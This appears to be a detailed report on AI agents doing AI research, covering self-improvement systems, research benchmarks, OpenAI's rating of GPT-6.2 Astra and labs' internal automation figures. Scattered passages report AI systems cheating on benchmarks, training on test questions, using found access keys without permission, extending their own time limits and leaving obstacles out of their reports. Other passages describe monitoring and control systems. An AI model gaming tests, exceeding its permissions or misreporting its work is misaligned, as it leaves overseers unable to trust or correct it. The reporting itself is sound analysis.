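The agents beat the baseline on every task, but the baselines were weak. In data selection, for instance, the baseline was random selection. The figures also come from whichever of three runs scored best during the search. The largest gain on a single benchmark, 13 points on the 2025 AIME, amounts to four of its 30 problems.

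Later progress did not always carry over to benchmarks hidden from the agents. In the later part of the search in one mathematics experiment, the average score rose from 47.8% to 54.4% on the benchmark that the agents could see, but fell from 46.7% to 41.1% on the hidden one. The hidden score was still above the baseline's 33.3%. Ding and colleagues suggest that the agents had begun to overfit to the scores they were shown.

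The study also found that, with one coordinator, running experiments and waiting for them took 57% to 69% of the time. Agents that thought instantly would therefore have finished only about 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast. The improvements also didn't feed back into the researcher, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the models it improved were far too weak to take over its job.

### Recursive Superintelligence

Richard Socher, whose tree networks at Stanford merged words into phrases, now runs a company that aims to automate this whole process. In a July talk, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) described his goal as a machine that will eventually make nearly all of humanity's inventions. The company raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by GV, one of its investors. Clune is a co-founder, and four employees worked with him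 on the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The company's first results appeared on 11 June 2026. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, codes it, runs the experiment, checks the result for reward hacking and uses what it has learned to choose the next experiment. The company reported records on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive |
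|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat | Train the best small language model in five minutes on one graphics processor | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Train a small model to a set quality as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Speed up 235 kernels, where 1 is the estimated hardware limit | 0.699 | 0.754 |

Bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The first benchmark comes from the researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose agent had found about 20 changes with gains that added up, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Dozens of people and hundreds of their agents have worked on the task together, and Recursive compared its system with their best solution. By the company's estimate, its solution trains to the quality of Karpathy's original overnight run about 1.3 times as fast as theirs. The gain on the speedrun was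 under 3%.

The company made these measurements itself, and nobody appears to have published an independent check. It has released the resulting code, so others could rerun it. Amazon's *Recursive Signs $410 Million Multi-Year Collaboration with AWS to Scale Self-Improving AI*, a July press release, repeats the claims without adding a test and also says that the system beat a two-year human record. METR (2026) had noted in April that AI agents had already produced four recent speedrun entries, so they probably contributed to that record.

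METR also warns that the models behind such agents may have seen the tricks they use during training, in public code or papers. Recursive concedes this possibility for a second NanoChat experiment, in which its system started from a deliberately basic model and still overtook the public solution. Combining known techniques into a faster training program is useful, but it is weaker evidence of research ability than inventing new ones.

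The June results do not yet meet Socher's own definition of recursive self-improvement. NDTV's *When AI Builds AI: The Future That's Closer Than You Think* reports his view that one AI improving another is just improvement, and that recursive self-improvement requires a system to run the whole cycle of ideas, coding and testing automatically on itself. Recursive's system automated that cycle, but it improved small training programs and kernels rather than itself.

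It is uncertain whether such gains carry over to large models. METR points out that Muon, an optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun, was later used to train the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. But Prime Intellect, which reports 153 agent runs on a version of the speedrun in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, has no strong conviction that methods found this way will scale or that developers would use them in real training. Recursive chose its benchmarks partly because they give a clear score quickly and with little noise, which few open research questions do.

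## AI agents tested as AI researchers, 2024 to 2026

In the self-improving systems above, people set the problem and a program usually calculated the score. The most restricted tests of AI agents give similar help, providing working code, a computing budget and a number to improve. The least restricted give the agent a research question and leave it to work out what would count as an answer. Agents now often do well when they have a number to improve, but there is less evidence on open research questions, and it is less favourable.

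### Engineering tasks with a score

In October 2024 OpenAI published MLE-bench, a set of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a dataset. Agents had 24 hours and one graphics processor per contest. The main measure was how often an agent would have won at least a bronze medal against the human entries on the original leaderboard. The best entry, OpenAI's o1-preview running in agent software from Weco, did so in 16.9% of contests. With eight attempts at each contest, it won a medal at least once in 34.1%. The contest organisers had already chosen the question, collected the data and set the measure of accuracy, so the agents' job was almost entirely engineering.

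A month later METR published RE-Bench, whose seven tasks are closer to the work of an AI company. They include writing a faster kernel, repairing a damaged language model and predicting the best settings for a training run that is too large to try. METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The starting code scored 0 and a strong reference solution scored 1. The comparison with the best agents depended on the time available:

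| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agent scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were slightly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

METR took the best of four eight-hour attempts as a person's 32-hour result. It split an agent's time into shorter runs and kept the best result. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, a big advantage when each had only two hours. One agent wrote a kernel that ran in 0.64 milliseconds, compared with 0.67 for the best human attempt. But people gained more from extra time, probably because they learned more from what they had already tried.

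OpenAI found a similar pattern in April 2025 with PaperBench, which requires agents to reproduce recent machine-learning papers without the original code. On a subset of three papers, o1 scored higher than machine-learning PhD students and graduates in the first few hours. After 48 hours, the humans had met 41.4% of the weighted requirements, compared with 26.6% for o1.

Later models scored higher on such tests, but sometimes by cheating. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its RE-Bench runs, including all 21 of its runs on one task. On the kernel task, it found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated. A rising score on a research benchmark is therefore hard to interpret unless someone has read the code that produced it.

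### Training another model

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests agents on a larger part of AI development: post-training, which turns a base model that has only learned to continue text into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small base model, one target test and ten hours on a single H100 graphics processor. It has to find or write the training data, choose a method, run the training and use the results to decide what to try next. The human baseline is the version of the same model that its developer post-trained and released.

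In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official versions. The newest scores, from *TrainExplorer* (2026) in November, are higher, but they cover only one base model at a time and so aren't directly comparable with those averages. These are for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B:

| Target test | Base model | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | Official version |
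|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 0.0% | 93.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 21.1% | 75.0% | 51.5% | 82.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 6.1% | 56.1% | 29.0% | 70.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.9% | 30.5% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| ArenaHard (difficult user requests) | 0.4% | 13.6% | 37.2% | 49.2% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.0% | 27.5% | 32.6% | 29.6% |
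| Weighted average, including a maths contest | 4.5% | 36.5% | 30.8% | 44.8% |

On the weighted average, GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap between the base model and the official version. That figure overstates how close the agent came to doing the developer's job, because an official version has one set of weights for all the tests and everything else its users want, while the agent optimises for one test at a time. Some of the gain also came from teaching the model to give its answers in the required form. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The base model scored 4.9%, which must be largely because the scoring program could not use many of its answers. The agents' GPQA scores are only a little better than guessing.

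Still, the agents had only ten hours and one processor, far less than the developers' staff had, so matching the staff's results even on a narrow target is useful. In the March tests, GPT-5.1 Codex Max had already brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, higher than Google's own version. Some agents took shortcuts by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model instead of training one, and some used access keys they had found to generate data without permission.

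Part of the improvement since March comes from the harness. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that raised scores by organising the agent's work. DataMaster, for example, stores alternative ways of preparing the data as branches of a tree and records what worked. AutoTrainess gives the agent separate, explicit procedures for planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and logging. RSI-Dojo instead generates large numbers of post-training tasks, so that developers can record agents working on them and train a model on the recordings. If that succeeds, later models will be better at post-training, but a high score on this type of task will be weaker evidence that they can do unfamiliar types of research.

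Agents have also competed with people at pretraining, though only on tiny models. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Codex and Claude Code spent two weeks on a version of the speedrun in which the aim is to reach a set quality in as few training steps as possible. They could change the optimizer, the schedules, the initial weights and some other settings. The agents did about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours of processor time, an average of 1.4 hours per run. Claude Opus 4.7 got the number of steps down to 2,930, which is 2% below the human record of 2,990. A search on this scale is practical because each run is so small, and a developer couldn't run 10,000 experiments on a frontier model to find a similar gain.

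### OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It is the first model rated High for AI self-improvement that OpenAI has released outside the company. In July, OpenAI had concluded that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached that level.

The rating comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, a model is rated High if its effect, relative to how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is equivalent to giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The next level, Critical, requires fully automated AI research. A model reaches it either by being a superhuman research scientist or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024,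 for several months in a row. A High rating therefore means that AI gives researchers substantial help. Only the Critical level includes a measured acceleration, and neither level requires the acceleration to be self-sustaining.

OpenAI assesses self-improvement with five tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, describes how each works:

| Test | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
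| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs in OpenAI experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days | Share solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a correct kernel for OpenAI's own chip | Speed compared with a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set quality on one H100 | Share of training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a base model in five hours on one H100 | Share of the gap to the official version closed |
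| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning problems, some from contests held in 2025 and 2026 | Rank among strong reference solutions |

This set replaced older tests when GPT-5.6 launched. In December 2025, OpenAI was still assessing GPT-5.2-Codex with 30 MLE-bench contests, ten PaperBench papers, code changes from its own staff, and questions about obstacles that had delayed its projects. Models were nearing the maximum score on one of the older tests, and OpenAI found that another contained problems that were unsolvable under the test conditions.

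Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the new system card, calls the NanoGPT result a huge jump. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cut training time by 42.87%, compared with 14.59% for GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model released with it. The September card gives a best human result for the same test:

| Solution | Training time saved | Speed compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
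| GPT-6.2 Sol | 14.59% | 1.17 times |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 42.87% | 1.75 times |
| Best human solution, as of September | 72.38% | 3.62 times |

The best human solution is still about twice as fast as Astra's. The card gives no time limit for the people who wrote that solution, so the comparison is not on an equal budget. OpenAI warned in September that the test uses a small training set-up and doesn't show that a model can design and run pretraining at frontier scale.

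The gap between Astra and Sol, which falls short of High, is surprising because the two are close on other measures. Mowshowitz notes that they are almost level on OpenAI's version of the capability index, and IBTimes UK reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra on a coding benchmark. General coding ability evidently doesn't translate directly into skill at speeding up a training run, so a capability index may be a poor guide to how much a model can contribute to AI research.

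The September card reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of the 41 debugging problems (78.05%), which was below the level OpenAI treats as an indication of High. OpenAI thinks better debugging could speed up research dramatically, because bugs waste computing time and delay results. It also expects debugging to be an early sign of growing research ability, because many of the tasks require searching through a lot of information but don't require new infrastructure. The debugging test is closer to a researcher's ordinary work than the other four tests, since its bugs came from real experiments.

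PostTrainBench Lite shows how a scoring rule can hide progress. The score is

(trained model − base model) / (official version − base model)

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. In the *TrainExplorer* results, GPT-5.6 Sol raised Qwen3-4B from 21.1% to 75.0% on GSM8K, and the official version scored 82.2%, so this formula would give 0.88. On BFCL, where the agent beat the official version, the formula would give exactly 1 however large its lead. Another language model checks for cheating, and a run that it classifies as cheating gets 0.

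The definition of High describes the effect on researchers across a whole company, which none of the five tests measures. Mowshowitz doubts that the tests alone give a full picture, but thinks they are good enough when combined with experience of using the model internally. Outsiders don't have that experience and have to rely on what the laboratories publish about their own work.

The system card also gives reasons for caution about Astra as a researcher. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A researcher who relies on such a report may build on a failed experiment. OpenAI's list of dangers includes a model that alters evaluation code or gives misleading accounts of experiments, which could pass for ordinary work and affect later models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad*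 (2026), before OpenAI expanded its staff's use of Astra, it tested the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and set up Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

### From an idea to a finished paper

In August 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI and academic colleagues introduced The AI Scientist, in which a language model proposes an idea, searches for similar work, edits and runs code, and writes a paper on the results. Each paper costs about $15 to produce. The first version started from working code that people had written for three topics. When experiments ran past the time limit, the system sometimes tried to raise the limit instead of making the code faster. Joeran Beel and colleagues tested it independently in 2025 and found that coding errors stopped 42% of its experiments and that it classified well-known techniques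 as new.

A second version, in 2025, no longer needed the starting code. It organised its experiments as a tree and continued from the most promising branches. With the organisers' agreement, Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. *Nature* published an account of the system in 2026.

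The successful paper tested whether a penalty on abrupt changes in an LSTM's hidden state would help the network combine familiar steps in new ways. The penalty didn't help, but a negative result suited the workshop, which was devoted to ideas that fail in practice. Sakana's staff had picked the three submissions from a larger number of generated papers and judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard. The workshop accepted 60–70% of submissions, compared with 20–30% for the conference. The staff also found mistaken citations, including one that credited the LSTM to a 2016 work by Ian Goodfellow instead of to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber.

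This was evidence that a program could produce a paper reviewers found acceptable, but weaker evidence of research ability, because workshop reviewers usually judge the paper without rerunning the experiments.

### Agents with a measurable research goal

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers worked on a problem where success was much easier to measure. In 2026 the company gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of studying weak-to-strong supervision, or how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

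The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered. If the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 80% right after training on correct answers, the gap is 20 points. A method that brings the strong model to 75% using only the teacher's labels recovers 15 of those points and scores 0.75.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving on earlier methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 after five more days, working about 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started from a different rough suggestion, and they shared their findings and code.

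The best method reached 0.94 on a new mathematics dataset but only 0.47 on a programming one. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it gave no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also gamed the score. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, bypassing the weak teacher. The experiment is strong evidence that agents can search a well-defined research problem faster than people can, but the methods they find may only work where they developed them.

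### Shadow evaluations

In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without using such a score, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors judge the results. They call this a shadow evaluation. Because the papers were not public, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online.

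The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of API credit to pay for using the model. They did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. The agents could build and run the experiments but fell short at the research itself, which includes deciding what to test and what the evidence supports.

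Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, since an agent that succeeded half the time would fail both a quarter of the time. The result is still informative because the judges knew each problem in depth, and because engineering was no longer the obstacle it had been for The AI Scientist in 2024.

### Why the results differ

The agents in the Anthropic experiment could submit a method, get a score and try again, whereas those in the shadow evaluations had no score to measure their progress. This matters more for agents than for people, because agents make up for unreliable judgement with many attempts. Suppose 5% of an agent's attempts are good. With a reliable score, 60 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one good result, and the agent can use the score to find it. Without a score, the agent has to choose among its 60 attempts by its own judgement, and if that is no better than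 chance, its answer is still good only 5% of the time.

Sakana's result falls in between. Its system had no reliable measure of a good paper, but Sakana's staff did some of the selection by picking three papers to submit. The standard was also lower. Sakana's reviewers had to decide whether a paper was worth discussing at a workshop, while Kirgis and colleagues' judges had to decide whether the agents had answered a question the judges had spent months on themselves. Newer models can't explain why Sakana's paper passed, because the agents that failed in July 2026 were far more capable than the ones that succeeded in 2025.

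### Measuring research taste

Research taste is the ability to pick promising ideas. On TasteVal, a benchmark from October 2026, the doubling time is about 3 months on one measure and 14.6 months on the other. If both trends held for a year, the first measure would grow about 16-fold and the second 1.8-fold.

Doubling times for the same ability can differ this much because they depend on the unit of measurement. In an invented example, one model picks ideas that rank in the top 10% of a large pool, and a model released ten months later picks ideas in the top 1%. Measured by rarity, the later model is ten times as selective, which is 3.3 doublings, or one every 3 months. But if the value of ideas follows a bell curve, its choices have moved from 1.28 to 2.33 standard deviations above the average, which is less than one doubling and gives a doubling time of nearly 12 months. Both figures are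 correct, but neither measures the time saved in research, which depends on how much sooner a project succeeds when it starts from a top 1% idea instead of a top 10% one.

### Choosing the question

The designer of a benchmark with a clear score has already made many of the decisions that require research taste. The designer chooses a question that matters, finds a way to measure the answer and makes sure an agent can make progress in the time allowed. Architecture search had the same limitation, because people had already filled the search space with sensible designs.

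A score also leaves out what researchers learn from failure. An experiment that shows within a day that an idea won't work in large models could save a company months, but it wouldn't improve the score on the NanoGPT test. A trick that works only in small models counts as much as one that developers could use in a frontier model, and telling the two apart is a large part of a research leader's job.

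Researchers can partly test a model's judgment by asking it to predict which of several ideas worked in past research. But results exist only for ideas that somebody tried, so the test can't show whether the model would have found a better idea that everybody overlooked. Published results may also be in the model's training data, and unpublished ones are hard to collect, which limits how many shadow evaluations anyone can run.

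A more direct test would be to give agents and experienced researchers the same budget, let them choose their own questions, and compare their findings after a year. But the agents would be out of date by then, and because sensible questions often lead nowhere, it would take many comparisons to separate good judgement from luck.

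## How much of their own research the laboratories hand to AI, 2025 to 2026

Frontier laboratories can see what work their own staff give to AI agents every day, and no benchmark can supply that evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on this in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief described it in more general terms. The figures cover real research, but each company chose what to count, and no two figures measure the same thing.

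### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

Anthropic reported that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code, its programming agent, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also estimated 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

Code merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and then began to climb. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

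Together, the two figures imply that the code not attributed to Claude, up to 20% of the total, could be as much as 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who now mostly direct and review agents are unlikely to be typing 60% more code than before. Anthropic explains that its records miss some of Claude's work and that the remainder includes automatically generated code, so people probably write much less than a fifth of the total.

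Later figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October for its stock-market listing. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September. From July through September, the average daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

The numbers behind the apparent rise from eight times to 45 times in a single quarter may not measure the same thing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a group of changes. The prospectus also doesn't specify how much of Claude's code reaches production without human changes. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that no third party has verified several of its operating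 figures. It also has a commercial interest in them because it sells Claude Code.

### Faster training code and better next steps

Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without failing any of the tests that show the code still works correctly. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

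The multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic cautions against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Engineers have already removed most of the waste from the code that trains frontier models. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% in 2025. The exercise is more useful for comparing models, since they all start from the same code, and by that measure the improvement in a year was very large.

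Another internal test comes closer to measuring research judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

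In these cases, the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 others, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Researchers don't know in advance which kind of decision they face. At win rates of 64% and 20%, always following the model would beat the researcher more than half the time only if the researcher chose badly in more than about two-thirds of all decisions.

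### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs, and how independently. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which had divided AI R&D into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. These are the levels that matter most for the results:

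| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People work without AI |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI identifies a problem, decides what to do, develops, tests and deploys a solution, with no person involved |

Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3, where people still direct the work closely. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

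Claude also did the rating. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that researchers sampled 20% of activity each week in July, and an agent based on Claude classified 15,000 tasks using Slack messages and other internal documents. Such records can leave out corrections made in conversation, and agents may document their work more thoroughly than people do. Either would make Claude's share look too high. A constant bias would distort the 26% figure more than the rise from under 1%, so the trend is more reliable than the level.

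A measure like this can also mislead if the work changes. If AI took over half of the old tasks and staff filled the time saved with new tasks that only people can do, AI's share of current work would understate how much of the old job it had taken over. Anthropic compared the tasks with a set from January and found no increase in entirely new human work, so this probably had little effect on the index.

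At AL4, a person can't watch each agent. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, while the company had 5,300 employees of all kinds at the end of September. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Anthropic calls the index a prototype and plans to let independent evaluators working inside the company monitor such figures.

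### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and announced that month that it had succeeded. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the intern can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose and specify the tasks, set research priorities and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system.

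The main supporting figure is that, by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, so one agent running day and night beside each researcher would produce three agent-workdays per human workday, whether or not it finished anything useful. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, observes that the figure may be misread as three additional researchers for each human one.

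OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That result excludes tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. The intern's definition includes tasks several times as long, so reaching the milestone does not mean that a researcher can leave an agent to complete a few days' work unattended.

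Usage is very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, while each of the top tenth used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases of AI R&D: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In January the output was mainly research and infrastructure code. By August agents were also doing much more monitoring of training runs and giving much more technical help. High-level planning remained a very small share, partly because OpenAI measured output in tokens, and deciding to abandon a project takes far fewer tokens than writing its code. OpenAI's figure therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%, even though both companies built on Epoch AI's work.

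The most persuasive evidence of time saved is a drop in requests for help. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and OpenAI found no sign that the requests had moved to another channel run by people. Several teams also saw fewer researchers come to their sessions for fixing experiments, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Fixing experiments faster probably shortens research more directly than producing more code does.

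### Google's shares and statements

Google has published shares of AI-written code for longer than Anthropic has, and its figures depend heavily on how it defines them. In June 2024 Google engineers reported that AI supplied half of the characters in new code. They counted the characters programmers accepted from AI suggestions as a share of those characters plus the ones people typed, leaving out anything pasted. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he put the share at well over 30%, this time counting code for which people had accepted AI suggestions.

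These figures cover all of Google, where most programmers work on products such as search and maps, so outsiders can learn little from them about how much of Gemini's development is done by AI.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, told the *Financial Times* in late November that recursive self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the capabilities of Google's Gemini models, according to Mathur (2026) in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. He also credited it with faster model development, Mint reports in *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. By recursive self-improvement he meant that AI systems help develop later ones, and he said that human oversight would remain essential.

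The claim is stronger than OpenAI's because it attributes a gain in capability to AI's help, but less published evidence supports it. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that the interview gave neither the size of the effect nor a full account of the training process. The saving Google measured from AlphaEvolve is much too small to explain a leap in capability.

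Elon Musk said in March 2026 that xAI might fully automate the improvement of its Grok models by the end of that year, and would do so no later than 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times. He, too, gave no measurement to support the claim.

### More code without more research

Most of these figures count activity, such as lines of code, hours of running time or money spent. Research goes faster only if the extra activity gets through every later stage. Suppose a team writes ten changes to its training code each week. Its reviewers can check 12, and its processors can run 11 experiments. AI then raises the number of changes written to 80:

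| Per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the team writes | 10 | 80 |
| Changes the reviewers can check | 12 | 12 |
| Experiments the processors can run | 11 | 11 |
| Changes that pass through all three stages | 10 | 11 |

Code output has risen eightfold, but the team tests only 10% more changes, and the review queue grows by 68 changes a week. If AI also takes over reviewing, the team still tests 11 changes a week, because it has the same number of processors. If it doubles its processors but keeps the same reviewers, it tests 12. It needs both improvements to reach 22.

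Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, so an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes, Anthropic found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. People or other tests would still have had to catch the rest.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on models in the class of GPT-6 Astra because of early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. The following week, those models' share of the processors used for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. Researchers quickly shifted processors to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had more experiments waiting than they could run. In such a laboratory, agents that write experiments faster mainly lengthen the queue, unless they also choose better experiments or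 reduce the computing power each one needs. OpenAI's researchers did run a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company notes that its computing power had also grown.

Agents can reduce the resources that experiments need. In its prospectus, Anthropic credits Claude's part in building its successors with improving "compute multipliers", the company's term for advances that let it train and run models with fewer resources. Published figures for these multipliers over time would be much better evidence of faster research than the amount of code produced.

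Some of the extra activity is also work that no one would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes helped Anthropic's customers but did not bring the next model forward by four years, because nobody would have delayed it to make them. Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, but no laboratory claims that its research sped up by anything like that factor.

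OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its activity figures, since the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. It still considers the figures consistent with its staff's impression that agents are meaningfully speeding up research. Anthropic argues that AI can speed up progress a great deal even if it never learns to choose research directions. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that a person who delegates this work can direct far more of it. The argument is sound for human time, but Anthropic concedes that experiments still require compute, however much of the work is delegated.

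### Developers who felt faster

Researchers know which tasks held them up, but their estimates of how much AI helps them may still be wrong. METR tested such estimates in a randomised trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers, who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years, listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

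The results are easiest to follow for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI:

| Measure | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%. With so few people, the estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39% longer. Even a 2% increase is far from the 20% cut the developers believed in. Screen recordings showed that they spent less time writing code and looking for information, but more time writing prompts, waiting and checking results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

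The slowdown may not apply to the laboratories in 2026, because the programmers in the trial knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and their tools were much weaker than today's agents. The trial's more lasting finding is that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI speeds up their work or slows it down.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI (interval: 38% faster to 9% slower). New recruits were 4% faster (interval: 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero effect.

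Some developers declined to join the experiment because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The remaining tasks were therefore probably those on which AI helped least. METR thought the true speed-up was likely larger than it had measured, but considered the data too weak to show how much larger, so it decided to redesign the study. A laboratory that ran such a trial on its own researchers would have the same problem, since most of them now use agents every day.

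### Surveys of laboratory staff

Anthropic has used its employees' estimates to support two quite different conclusions. In March 2026 it polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so it left out extra work such as the 800 fixes. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's research, but found it plausible that many of its technical staff were working several times faster.

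In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that AI was far from taking over research. Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating R&D in any field. METR reviewed that argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. METR thought the survey provided little information about the risk because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and leading or unhelpful framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In addition, Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

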